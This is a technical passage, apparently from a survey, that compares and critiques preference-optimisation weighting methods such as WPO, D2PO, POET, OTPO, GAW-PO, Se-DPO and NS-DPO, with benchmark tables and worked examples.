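Discounting unlikely responses could weaken the training signal from answers the model needs to learn. In the drug-interaction comparison, if the aligned weights are 0.4 for the correct answer and 1 for the policy's own fluent mistake, WPO multiplies the comparison's loss by 0.4. A version that weights only by the rejected response would leave the loss unchanged.

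Zhou and colleagues found that weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as full WPO. Weighting by the chosen response alone always did worse than WPO, and usually worse than DPO. One plausible reason is that a policy can gain a lot from a good answer it would never have found, whereas suppressing an error it would never make helps little.

Length normalisation reduces the risk that WPO will discount small corrections. If a 50-token answer differs from the policy's own by a single word, and that word has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the response's weight falls by about 13 per cent. Unfamiliar wording throughout an answer lowers the weight much more. WPO is therefore more likely to discount an unfamiliar style or line of reasoning than an isolated fact.

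*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, October 2026) tested training on examples from outside the model, using two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. Each chosen response was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger generator, and each rejected response was speech from the model being trained. The table gives word error rates (%) on the LibriTTS test set at $\beta = 0.1$, where lower is better. APO-zero and NCA are preference losses that act on the chosen and rejected scores separately.

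| Student and expert speech | Before training | DPO | WPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 4.81 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.22 | 3.32 | 3.62 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 13.03 | 11.78 | 9.71 |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 6.73 | 7.20 |

WPO has no consistent advantage over DPO here. It greatly reduced the damage that training on human recordings did to GPT-SoVITS, but the model was still worse than before training. On a second test set, WPO beat DPO in only one of the four settings. With $\beta = 0.01$, training on recordings raised CosyVoice's error rate to 29.78 per cent with DPO and 25.57 per cent with WPO, while the rate stayed below 4 per cent with APO-zero and NCA. Vu and colleagues caution that these are point estimates, so the small differences may not be meaningful.

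They also tried bringing the expert examples closer to the student. In the first stage of this "bridge" training, each chosen response began with expert speech and continued with the student's own. The second stage used full expert speech and fresh rejected responses. With human recordings, this lowered WPO's error rate from 4.81 to 4.18 per cent for CosyVoice and from 13.03 to 9.49 per cent for GPT-SoVITS. But for CosyVoice with synthetic speech, the rate rose from 3.22 to 4.29 per cent, so the more distant examples worked better in that case. The two procedures differed in several ways, so closeness to the student may not have caused either effect.

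The probability of the expert speech did not predict the outcome any better. After DPO training on synthetic speech, CosyVoice made fewer errors, even though the average log-probability of expert tokens fell by 0.318.

### A learned balance between stored and fresh comparisons

Weighting cannot add responses that the dataset lacks. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines weighting with generating new responses. Its method, MetaAPO, trains a small two-layer network alongside the policy. The network takes the policy's score for a stored comparison, $\ell_{\text{off}} = \log\sigma(m)$, and returns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

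With probability $1-w$, the policy then writes eight new responses to the same prompt, and a reward model ranks them to make a fresh pair with score $\ell_{\text{on}}$. The training loss combines both pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MetaAPO}} = -\big[w\,\ell_{\text{off}} + (1-w)\,\ell_{\text{on}}\big].$$

In the published algorithm, only prompts that receive fresh responses enter this step. A stored comparison with a weight of $w = 0.9$ therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being used. A comparison's expected influence is proportional to $w(1-w)$, which is greatest at $w = 0.5$.

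Every eight updates, the small network adjusts its parameters to reduce the same loss on recent data. Suppose a stored pair has a margin of 0 and a fresh pair a margin of 2, giving losses of 0.693 and 0.127. Lowering the stored pair's weight $w$ from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the combined loss from 0.41 to 0.24. The network therefore learns to favour whichever pair the policy already fits better, and its training doesn't measure whether either pair improves held-out answers. Yang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difference between the scores as the potential benefit of fresh data.

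The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. Online DPO uses only newly generated responses.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| DPO, stored data | 25.2 | 36.8 |
| SimPO, stored data | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Online DPO | 40.0 | 46.6 |
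| MetaAPO | 43.2 | 47.7 |

MetaAPO generated fresh responses for about 58 per cent of the prompts. For Llama, generating them for every prompt while keeping the learned weights gave a score of 42.0, so the extra responses did not help. Weighting stored and fresh pairs equally lowered the score to 37.7, below Online DPO. Replacing the trained network with a fixed formula gave 40.5. The balance between the two sources clearly mattered, even though the network's training objective measures their value only indirectly.

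### Weighting old data or generating new responses

Two of the studies measured both approaches. The table below shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Zhou and colleagues, and win rates against reference answers for Ackermann and colleagues. To train on new responses, Zhou and colleagues used DPO on a mixture of the policy's own samples and answers from GPT-4-Turbo, while Ackermann and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the stored comparisons.

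| Study, model and task | DPO, stored data | WPO, stored data | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Mistral-7B, instructions | 20.6 | 24.4 | 37.9 |
| Zhou, Llama-3-8B, instructions | 28.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| Ackermann, Pythia-1B, summaries | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 |
| Ackermann, Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Ackermann, Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 |
| Ackermann, Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 |
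| Ackermann, Pythia-1B, chatbot | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 |
| Ackermann, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chatbot | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 |

When new responses helped, they usually helped far more than weighting did. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, new responses raised DPO's score by 16 to 17 points, while weighting the old data raised it by 4 to 6. Adding WPO's weights to the new data raised the score by a further 4.1 points for Mistral and 1.6 for Llama. But the new data included answers from GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model, so the gain from new data does not measure the value of on-policy responses alone.

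Reinforcement learning did worse than DPO in three of the six tests by Ackermann and colleagues. They also found that the offline methods did better when few comparisons were available, possibly because the reward model is then too inaccurate to judge new responses. Yang and colleagues' results are another reason to be careful about the size of the benefit. For Llama, SimPO came within two points of Online DPO without generating any responses, so most of DPO's disadvantage there may have come from its loss rather than from the stored responses.

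On-policy responses can also be poor. Zhou and colleagues found that purely on-policy data worked better than purely off-policy data for Llama but slightly worse for Mistral, which they attribute to the lower quality of Mistral's own samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that using too much on-policy data can make training unstable. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) found that on-policy responses were not always more effective, and concludes that the mismatch between the data and the policy is "not the sole, or even the primary factor" in alignment. It treats the diversity and quality of the responses as separate influences, and WPO's weight measures neither.

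## Weighting tokens within a response

Token weights can separate the useful part of a response from the rest, which a single weight on the whole comparison cannot do. They can therefore keep the policy from fitting a label mainly through incidental words. It is difficult to decide which tokens deserve more weight because the annotator marked only the winning response. The simplest schemes set weights by position or length, and others compare the content of the two responses or the gradients they produce.

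### D2PO's decay by position

D2PO gives the most weight to the opening of a response. Shao and colleagues compared three open instruction-tuned models with the same models after DPO. The KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was largest at the start of the response and smaller at later positions. The models' probabilities for the actual tokens also rose along the response, reaching about 0.9. Shao and colleagues conclude that later tokens have little room for improvement, and that a better opening improves the text that follows.

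This evidence is indirect. The first words of a response are the least predictable, so almost any training is likely to change them most. If DPO already concentrates on the opening, that could equally be an argument against giving it extra weight.

If $s_{w,t}$ and $s_{l,t}$ are the shares of the implicit reward that come from token $t$ of the chosen and rejected responses, the D2PO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t \gamma_{\text{pos}}^{\,t}\, s_{w,t} - \sum_t \gamma_{\text{pos}}^{\,t}\, s_{l,t}\Big), \qquad 0 < \gamma_{\text{pos}} < 1.$$

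Setting $\gamma_{\text{pos}} = 1$ gives DPO. With $\gamma_{\text{pos}} = 0.98$, the value Shao and colleagues prefer, a token's weight is 0.13 at position 100 and 0.018 at position 200. The weights of all positions sum to at most 50, and the first 34 positions account for about half of that.

The same loss follows from a modified Bradley–Terry model in which each token is an action with its own reward, and a reward at position $t$ is weighted by $\gamma_{\text{pos}}^{\,t}$. For the best policy, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the discounted value of the text up to and including that token, minus the value of the text before it. When these terms are summed with weights $\gamma_{\text{pos}}^{\,t}$, all the values cancel except that of the starting point, which is the same for both responses and so drops out of the comparison. D2PO therefore fits annotators who discount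 later text, so that an error at position 200 matters less than 2 per cent as much as one in the first word.

Shao and colleagues use "temporal decay" to refer to token position, so the weights are the same for a judgement from 2020 and one from last week. NS-DPO, by contrast, weights comparisons by age. Shao and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that their method "remains responsive to evolving human preferences". They do not test this in the main experiments or in the appendices, which cover other judge models, a larger model, decay from different starting points and the proofs. All the training uses fixed sets of comparisons based on UltraFeedback. They also do not directly test their claim about overfitting, because they do not compare the fit to training comparisons with the fit to held-out ones.

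### Results on and off policy

Shao and colleagues trained three models on the off-policy and on-policy versions of UltraFeedback, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. These are the off-policy results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and all figures in per cent:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | D2PO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 0.8 | 43.0 | 27.7 | 1.4 | 37.0 |
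| Gemma-2-9B | 48.8 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 42.5 | 31.6 | 50.2 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 49.3 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 51.8 |

D2PO beats DPO in every column of the results table, but IPO scores higher than D2PO on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, at 45.7. SimPO collapses on the same data and produces almost no text.

The on-policy results are the source of the gains in the abstract, 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard. Those figures compare D2PO with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. An appendix also gives scores for DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, which are considerably higher:

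| Model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO | Arena-Hard: DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.6 | 49.9 | 53.5 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.4 | 57.1 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 63.6 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 53.7 | 59.1 | 60.5 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

D2PO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks to between 1.5 and 4.8 points against the better DPO setting. On Arena-Hard, it leads by at most 2.1 points and trails on Mistral-NeMo. SimPO scores slightly higher than D2PO on AlpacaEval 2 for the largest model, 61.3 against 60.5. Leaving out the reference model made little difference to D2PO on this data.

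In a human evaluation with Gemma-2-9B, four people each compared 50 pairs of answers per benchmark. D2PO beat DPO on 116 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, tied on 36 and lost on 48. On Arena-Hard, it won 107, tied 62 and lost 31. Counting a tie as half a win, D2PO's win rate was 67 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 69 per cent on Arena-Hard. The paper's text swaps these two percentages.

D2PO lowered Llama's scores on tests of general ability less than DPO did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the starting model scored 61.7, compared with 61.4 after D2PO and 56.7 after DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 78.5 to 72.0 after D2PO and to 70.5 after DPO. D2PO's 6.5-point drop means the abstract's claim about general capabilities is too strong for this case.

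### Counting positions from the prompt

By default, D2PO counts positions from the start of the prompt. If the prompt has 100 tokens, the first token of each response has a weight of 0.13, and the decay continues from there. Scaling all the response tokens' weights by the same factor lowers the effective $\beta$, here from 0.1 to 0.013. A 114-token prompt lowers it to 0.01, the better setting for DPO.

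An ablation tested decay from the start of the response instead. Both versions beat DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but Shao and colleagues describe the default as "much better" and attribute the difference to proper scaling. The prompt offset thus accounts for a substantial part of the gain, which can be roughly estimated by lowering $\beta$ in plain DPO. Lowering it to 0.01 recovers 39 per cent of D2PO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama, 58 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and 45 per cent for Mistral-NeMo. On Arena-Hard it recovers more than half for Llama, nearly 90 per cent for Gemma and more than all of it for Mistral-NeMo. Decay within the response probably still adds some benefit, mainly on AlpacaEval 2.

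The offset also unintentionally weights whole comparisons by prompt length. With a 300-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of 0.002, so a comparison with a long prompt, such as a request to summarise an article, would contribute very little to training. A one-line question would keep most of its influence. Prompt length has no obvious connection with how well a comparison reflects people's preferences. In the modified Bradley–Terry model, this weighting would mean that annotators choose almost at random whenever the prompt is long.

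The other decay shapes that Shao and colleagues tried on Gemma-2-9B fit this explanation. "Head" weights keep only the opening part of the response, and linear weights fall steadily to zero. They scored 54.7 and 54.5 respectively on AlpacaEval 2, just above DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, although Shao and colleagues report that they did worse than DPO. Power-law weights, $1/t^{\gamma}$, scored 57.7, against 59.7 for exponential decay, but led on Arena-Hard with 71.2 against 66.4. After a 100-token prompt, power-law weights with an exponent of 1 fall only to a third of their initial value over the next 200 tokens, whereas exponential weights at 0.98 fall to 0.018 of theirs. A scheme can evidently do well without steep decay inside the response if its weights are small overall.

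Values of $\gamma_{\text{pos}}$ above 1 hurt performance. At 1.01, Llama's on-policy score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 38.3, below the untrained model's 40.1, and at 1.02 training collapsed for the other two models. Shao and colleagues take this as proof that early tokens matter most. But a weight of $1.01^t$ reaches 2.7 at position 100 and 53 at position 400, so the experiment also greatly increased the effective $\beta$. A fair test of weighting later tokens more heavily would keep the total weight constant.

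### The theorem about the best decay rate

Shao and colleagues support the choice of $\gamma_{\text{pos}} < 1$ with a bound on how much total reward a policy can lose compared with the best one. Let $H$ be the response length in tokens, $R$ the largest possible reward for one token, and $\delta$ the average mismatch between the two policies, measured by total variation distance. The sum of the token weights is $W = (1-\gamma_{\text{pos}}^H)/(1-\gamma_{\text{pos}})$, and the bound is

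$$2R\,\big[(H - W) + \delta W^2\big].$$

The first term of the bound comes from ignoring later rewards, and it falls as $\gamma_{\text{pos}}$ rises, while the second term grows. Because the terms move in opposite directions, Shao and colleagues infer that some value of $\gamma_{\text{pos}}$ between 0 and 1 minimises the bound.

That does not follow. With $\delta$ held fixed, the expression in brackets changes with $W$ at the rate $-1 + 2\delta W$, so it is lowest at $W = 1/(2\delta)$. But $W$ cannot exceed $H$, its value without decay. If $\delta$ is at most $1/(2H)$, the bound keeps falling as $\gamma_{\text{pos}}$ rises to 1, so it is lowest with no decay. For a 200-token response, this holds for any mismatch $\delta$ up to 0.0025.

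With a larger mismatch, the bound does have its minimum at a decay rate below 1. At $\delta = 0.01$ the minimum is at $W = 50$, close to the total weight at $\gamma_{\text{pos}} = 0.98$. This agreement means little, because the bound there is $350R$ and the loss over 200 tokens can never exceed $400R$. The argument also ignores that changing the decay rate changes the policy that training produces, and therefore $\delta$.

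### Length bias

DPO tends to make answers longer. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the difference in total token weight between the two responses in a preference pair. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so this difference equals the difference in length.

Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has lowered the log-probability of every token in both by 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO margin is −1 and the pull is 0.73. If the shorter response had been chosen instead, the margin would be 1 and the pull 0.27. The pull is therefore almost three times as strong when the longer response is chosen, even though nothing about quality has changed. Under D2PO with $\gamma_{\text{pos}} = 0.98$, the margin in the first case is only −0.03. On 1,000 sampled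 comparisons, Shao and colleagues found that DPO's loss was higher when the chosen response was longer, and that D2PO narrowed the gap.

Several other methods equalise the totals more directly. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. SamPO (Lu and colleagues, 2024) randomly samples as many tokens from the longer response as the shorter one has. LDDPO keeps every token but reduces the weight of those beyond the shorter length to a constant $\alpha$. POET, described in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter. The table shows the weights for the same pair of responses, which are 300 and 100 tokens long.

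| Method | Total weight, chosen | Total weight, rejected | Share of the chosen response's weight on its first 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 300 | 100 | 17% |
| SimPO | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| SamPO | 100 | 100 | 17% on average |
| LDDPO, α = 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 25% |
| D2PO, γ_pos = 0.98 | 49.9 | 43.4 | 64% |
| POET | 100 | 100 | 50% |

D2PO did not reliably shorten answers. Compared with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, its AlpacaEval 2 answers in the on-policy tests were 13 per cent shorter for Llama and 11 per cent shorter for Mistral-NeMo, but 12 per cent longer for Gemma-2-9B. After off-policy training, they were longer for all three models. Weighting tokens nearly equally removes one incentive for length, but it does not remove any preference for long answers in the labels.

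### Cutting both responses to the same length

POET changes only the data, not the loss. Xiao and colleagues compared it with D2PO and SamPO on Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback responses from other models. Win rates are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, in per cent, and length is the average length of the model's answers on that benchmark.

| Token scheme | DPO loss: win rate | Length | SimPO loss: win rate | Length |
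|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 1,569 | 20.0 | 1,777 |
| D2PO | 15.1 | 1,925 | 12.5 | 1,127 |
| SamPO | 22.4 | 1,319 | 19.6 | 1,789 |
| POET | 24.7 | 1,401 | 24.2 | 1,939 |

D2PO scores only 2.2 points higher than DPO here, and combining it with SimPO seriously hurts performance. Xiao and colleagues based their training settings on an earlier study that had tuned them for each method, so D2PO may have had less to gain by lowering $\beta$.

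SamPO chooses tokens at random, with no preference for the opening, yet achieves 9.5 of POET's 11.8 points of improvement with the DPO loss, so position is not the main reason for POET's success with that loss. Cutting responses without equalising their lengths helps much less. DPO scored 17.2 when Xiao and colleagues kept the first half of each response, and 24.9 when they first cut both responses to the shorter length and then kept half of that. Keeping only a quarter of the shorter length still gave 23.5, so most of the later text was dispensable in this setting.

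Cutting a response short is safe only if the label still applies to what remains. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on openings of equal length leads to the same best policy as DPO, provided each label accounts for how well the text can continue from that point. Existing labels were given to finished responses, so the proof alone does not justify reusing them. They therefore cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had a model complete each opening, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality appeared early and then grew more and more slowly. This is better evidence for the importance of openings than D2PO's KL measurements, because it concerns answer quality, not only how much training changed the answers.

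In a separate check of POET's own truncation, the original ranking held in 91.4 per cent of pairs for Mistral and in 93.8 and 98.5 per cent for two Llama datasets. Xiao and colleagues report that POET lowered SimPO's score by 2.8 points on the Llama dataset with 93.8 per cent agreement and raised it by 2.0 points on the one with 98.5 per cent. They conclude that the method needs a high rate of agreement, but Mistral had the lowest rate and still gained 4.2 points with SimPO, which contradicts this. They warn that Mistral's rate may be an underestimate because the model that completed the truncated responses differed from those that wrote the data.

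POET helps less when the trained model wrote the responses. It raised DPO's length-controlled score from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 36.3 to 29.1. It helped most clearly in safety training, where the first words of a response often determine whether the model refuses. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 45.2 to 82.1 per cent for Mistral and from 78.3 to 87.3 per cent for Llama.

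### Giving weight to what the responses share

OTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, chooses weights by content. It represents each token by the model's internal state at that point and measures the distance between every token in the chosen response and every token in the rejected one. An optimal transport algorithm then matches tokens across the two responses, favouring pairs that are close together. The match may be incomplete, so a token without a close counterpart receives little weight. OTPO adds up the amounts matched to each token, then rescales them so that the weights in each response total the length of the shorter response. For example, if the amounts for a four-token response are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other response has three tokens, the final weights are 1.2, 1.2, 0.45 and 0.15.

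Li and colleagues compare this with majority voting. If both responses mention something, it is probably relevant to the question, while unmatched text is more likely to be padding. But shared content cannot by itself explain why one response won. If one answer includes a crucial warning about a drug and the other omits it, OTPO may give the warning less weight because it has no counterpart. OTPO is more convincing when two answers address the same point in parallel phrases and only one gets it right.

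On Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with UltraFeedback prompts, OTPO had a length-controlled win rate of 53.4 per cent, against 48.1 for DPO and 52.2 for SamPO. The ablation separates its two ingredients:

| Version | Win rate, % |
|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1 |
| Content weights, each response keeps its own total | 48.5 |
| Uniform weights, equal totals | 52.6 |
| Content weights, equal totals (OTPO) | 53.4 |

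Making the totals equal provides 85 per cent of the improvement by itself. Matching the content adds 0.4 points to plain DPO and 0.8 points once the totals are equal. Equal totals may matter less on HelpSteer2, where DPO hardly lengthened the answers. SamPO scored 27.0 there, below DPO's 27.9, while OTPO scored 29.6.

OTPO also led SamPO by 8.6 points on summaries, but the test counted any summary over a certain length as a loss. In a human evaluation, two experts preferred OTPO's answers to the untrained model's in 62 and 64 per cent of cases, compared with 56 and 54 per cent for SimPO, the next best method. The evaluation used only 50 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

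### Protecting useful text in the rejected response

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and weakens the penalty on rejected text that resembles good behaviour. It does this because a rejected answer is seldom wrong throughout. The answer may contain correct arithmetic or useful formatting, and DPO lowers the probability of those tokens along with the mistakes.

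To find the tokens worth protecting, GAW-PO computes the gradient that would make each rejected token more likely. It compares this direction with two others, the gradient that would make the paired chosen response more likely and the average of such gradients over the whole dataset. A high inner product with either means that penalising the token would work against good answers. If $h_t$ is the larger of the two inner products for token $t$, its weight is

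$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{h_t}{\max_{k}|h_{k}|}\right),$$

where the maximum runs over the tokens of the rejected response. Chosen tokens all keep a weight of 1. Separate gradients for every parameter would be too expensive, so GAW-PO measures them in a much smaller set of parameters attached to the frozen model.

The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the most objectionable token therefore gets a smaller penalty than in DPO, and a token with no alignment gets half the DPO penalty. These smaller penalties across all tokens may account for some of the method's effect, regardless of how well the method identifies useful tokens.

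The weighting also affects text that both responses share. Under DPO, identical openings have the same log-ratios, which cancel in the margin. Under GAW-PO, if a shared token has a weight of 0.3 in the rejected response, 70 per cent of its log-ratio stays in the margin, and training raises its probability. The policy therefore gets some direct encouragement to imitate the chosen response, which DPO does not provide.

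Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 209,000 comparisons and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO's average score was 0.97 points above DPO's and 0.65 above the best competing method's. Those differences are small, but as $\beta$ fell, DPO deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO continued to improve. That fits the idea that DPO harms useful behaviour when it lowers the probability of rejected responses too much.

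The GAW-PO paper criticises AAO, an earlier method that also gives shared tokens less weight, for comparing tokens without their context. If the correct solution contains a "2" anywhere, AAO can treat a wrong "2" in the rejected solution as shared and give it less weight. GAW-PO can treat the two differently because it uses gradients, which depend on the surrounding text.

### Weights that change during training

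GAW-PO computes its weights once, before training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) argue in *Se-DPO* that fixed weights become outdated because the important tokens change as the policy learns. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and, at 15 checkpoints, ranked the tokens of 200 comparisons by the size of their implicit reward. The highest-ranked tokens early and late in training overlapped by only 56 per cent. In a separate run with Se-DPO's learned weights, the top 20 per cent of tokens early in training and at the end overlapped by 33.6 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

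Se-DPO recalculates its weights at every update. A token gets more weight if its implicit reward is large in either direction, and less if the reference model was very uncertain at that position. This rule comes from treating each token's implicit reward as a true value $r_t$ plus independent noise with variance $v_t$. The weights that minimise the noise in the total for a fixed amount of signal are then proportional to $|r_t|/v_t$. Neither $r_t$ nor $v_t$ is observable, so a tiny neural network learns to compute the weight from the token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. The weights in each response average 1, and the first 4 per cent of training uses plain DPO.

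This could amplify the problem that token weights are supposed to solve. Suppose two tokens contribute 0.4 and 1.6 to a margin of 2. If their weights are proportional to those contributions and average 1, the weights are also 0.4 and 1.6, and the margin becomes 2.72. If the second token is an incidental comma that the policy has learned to associate with good answers, Se-DPO would give that comma even more influence. The weighting network trains on the same preference loss as the policy, so it has no independent evidence about which tokens mattered to the annotator. Earlier work had found that DPO's implicit reward can favour punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unstable estimates early in training, and report that in code their finished model gave more weight to instructions and variable names than to comment markers.

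With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labels from the reward model ArmoRM, Se-DPO had a win rate of 50.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 without length control, against 40.8 for DPO. Length control barely changed the lead (47.4 against 38.2), even though Se-DPO's answers were about a fifth longer. Se-DPO also led on Arena-Hard, by 43.3 to 36.2. But on MT-Bench it scored 6.9, below both DPO (8.2) and the model before training (7.9). With labels from another reward model, it scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, with category scores ranging from over 9 for writing to about 4 for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The evidence of improvement therefore comes mostly from open-ended answers.

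A version with fixed weights scored only 41.2 on AlpacaEval 2, which Zhao and colleagues present as proof that the weights must change during training. But it froze its weights at the end of the short warm-up, when by their own account the estimates were still unreliable. Taking fixed weights from a finished DPO run would be a fairer comparison. The results also depend heavily on the length of the warm-up. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, Arena-Hard scores were 22.1 with no warm-up, 28.8 with 4 per cent, 22.8 with 20 per cent and 25.2 with 50 per cent, while DPO scored 23.2. This irregular pattern suggests that scores may vary by several points between runs by chance.

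### When a late token decides

Position weights are least suitable when a single late token determines whether the answer is right. Suppose a model fills in a medical form, and the chosen and rejected versions are identical until position 200, where one records an allergy as "yes" and the other as "no". The shared tokens cancel, so the whole margin comes from that last entry. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO reaches a margin of 2 once the log-ratios of the two entries differ by 20. D2PO at $\gamma_{\text{pos}} = 0.98$ gives the entry a weight of 0.018, so it would need a difference of more than 1,100 to reach the same margin, and it learns almost nothing from a highly informative comparison.

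POET would keep the entry in this example because the forms are equally long. If the chosen form had a longer free-text field earlier, POET could cut off the entry that made the form correct. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail on mathematical reasoning, where the final answer can decide the label, but say that developers rarely use DPO-style training for such tasks. Uni-DPO and GAW-PO, however, both apply DPO-style training to mathematical reasoning.

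Fodeh and colleagues designed *TAB-PO* (2026) for structured output of this kind, where a few tokens are critical. Its barrier adapts to individual tokens, and Zhao and colleagues class it among the methods that need no external model to find the important tokens. When a form has a fixed layout, a developer may not need to estimate importance, because the layout shows which fields carry the answer. Free text has no such layout. A weighting scheme that works for chat can easily put its smallest weights on the tokens that matter most in a form or a proof.

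## Weighting comparisons by age

Preference drift is change in people's preferences over calendar time. It can make a comparison a poor guide to current preferences even if the label was accurate, the model can still learn from it, and the responses resemble the model's own writing. For example, an annotator who in 2020 preferred travel advice that told people to stay at home labelled the comparison correctly. But DPO's loss does not account for dates, so it treats that judgement as evidence of what people want today.

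Suppose annotators compared the same two pieces of travel advice at 100 time steps. In the first 80 steps, 90 per cent of them preferred the advice to stay at home, but in the last 20 only 10 per cent did. Overall, 74 per cent of the labels favour staying at home, so DPO's margin converges to 1.05 in favour of that advice, even though 90 per cent of annotators now reject it. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct this. Random flips at a rate below one half leave the majority's choice unchanged, but outdated labels can reverse it because they mostly favour the same option and can outnumber the current ones.

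### A reward that depends on time

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the method of Son and colleagues, requires a time step $t_i$ for each comparison, recording when someone made the judgement. The current step is $T$ and the newest training data come from step $T-1$. In the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, the hidden reward can change from step to step:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,t) - r(x,y_l,t)\big).$$

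A developer wants the reward at step $T$, for which there are no comparisons yet. NS-DPO treats every old comparison as if the current reward had produced it, and gives it less weight the older it is. The estimated reward is the one that minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma_{\text{age}}^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big), \qquad 0 < \gamma_{\text{age}} < 1.$$

Writing this reward in terms of the policy, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the DPO loss with a pair weight:

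$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS-DPO}} = -\sum_i \gamma_{\text{age}}^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(m_i).$$

The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and each step further back in time multiplies the weight by $\gamma_{\text{age}}$. Setting $\gamma_{\text{age}} = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. The weights depend only on the comparisons' dates, whereas D2PO's weights depend on token position.

DPO's sigmoid factor counteracts the age discount. If the policy has adopted the current preference with a margin of 3, the sigmoid factor gives an outdated label about twenty times the gradient weight of a current one. With $\gamma_{\text{age}} = 0.95$, the outdated label must be nearly 60 steps older than the current one before the discount cancels this difference.

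### What the discount costs

In most of their language-model experiments, Son and colleagues used 100 time steps and $\gamma_{\text{age}} = 0.95$. The oldest step then has a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or 0.006. Discounting old data also leaves less information to learn from. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would estimate an average with the same precision. With equal numbers of comparisons at each step, it is about 39 per cent of the dataset in this setting, which makes the random error about 1.6 times as large.

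A sliding window is a simpler alternative that gives full weight to the last $w$ steps and discards everything earlier. The table compares the two methods when preferences change suddenly at step 81.

| Scheme | Weight of the oldest step | Effective sample, % of data | Weight on comparisons since the change, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| γ_age = 0.99 | 0.37 | 92 | 29 |
| γ_age = 0.95 | 0.006 | 39 | 65 |
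| γ_age = 0.90 | 0.00003 | 19 | 88 |
| Window of 33 steps | 0 | 33 | 61 |
| Window of 20 steps | 0 | 20 | 100 |

In the travel example, a decay factor of 0.95 gives the current preference 62 per cent of the weighted vote. The margin for the right response is then 0.47, although it should be 2.20 based on today's opinion. Any factor above about 0.968 would leave the outdated preference in the majority.

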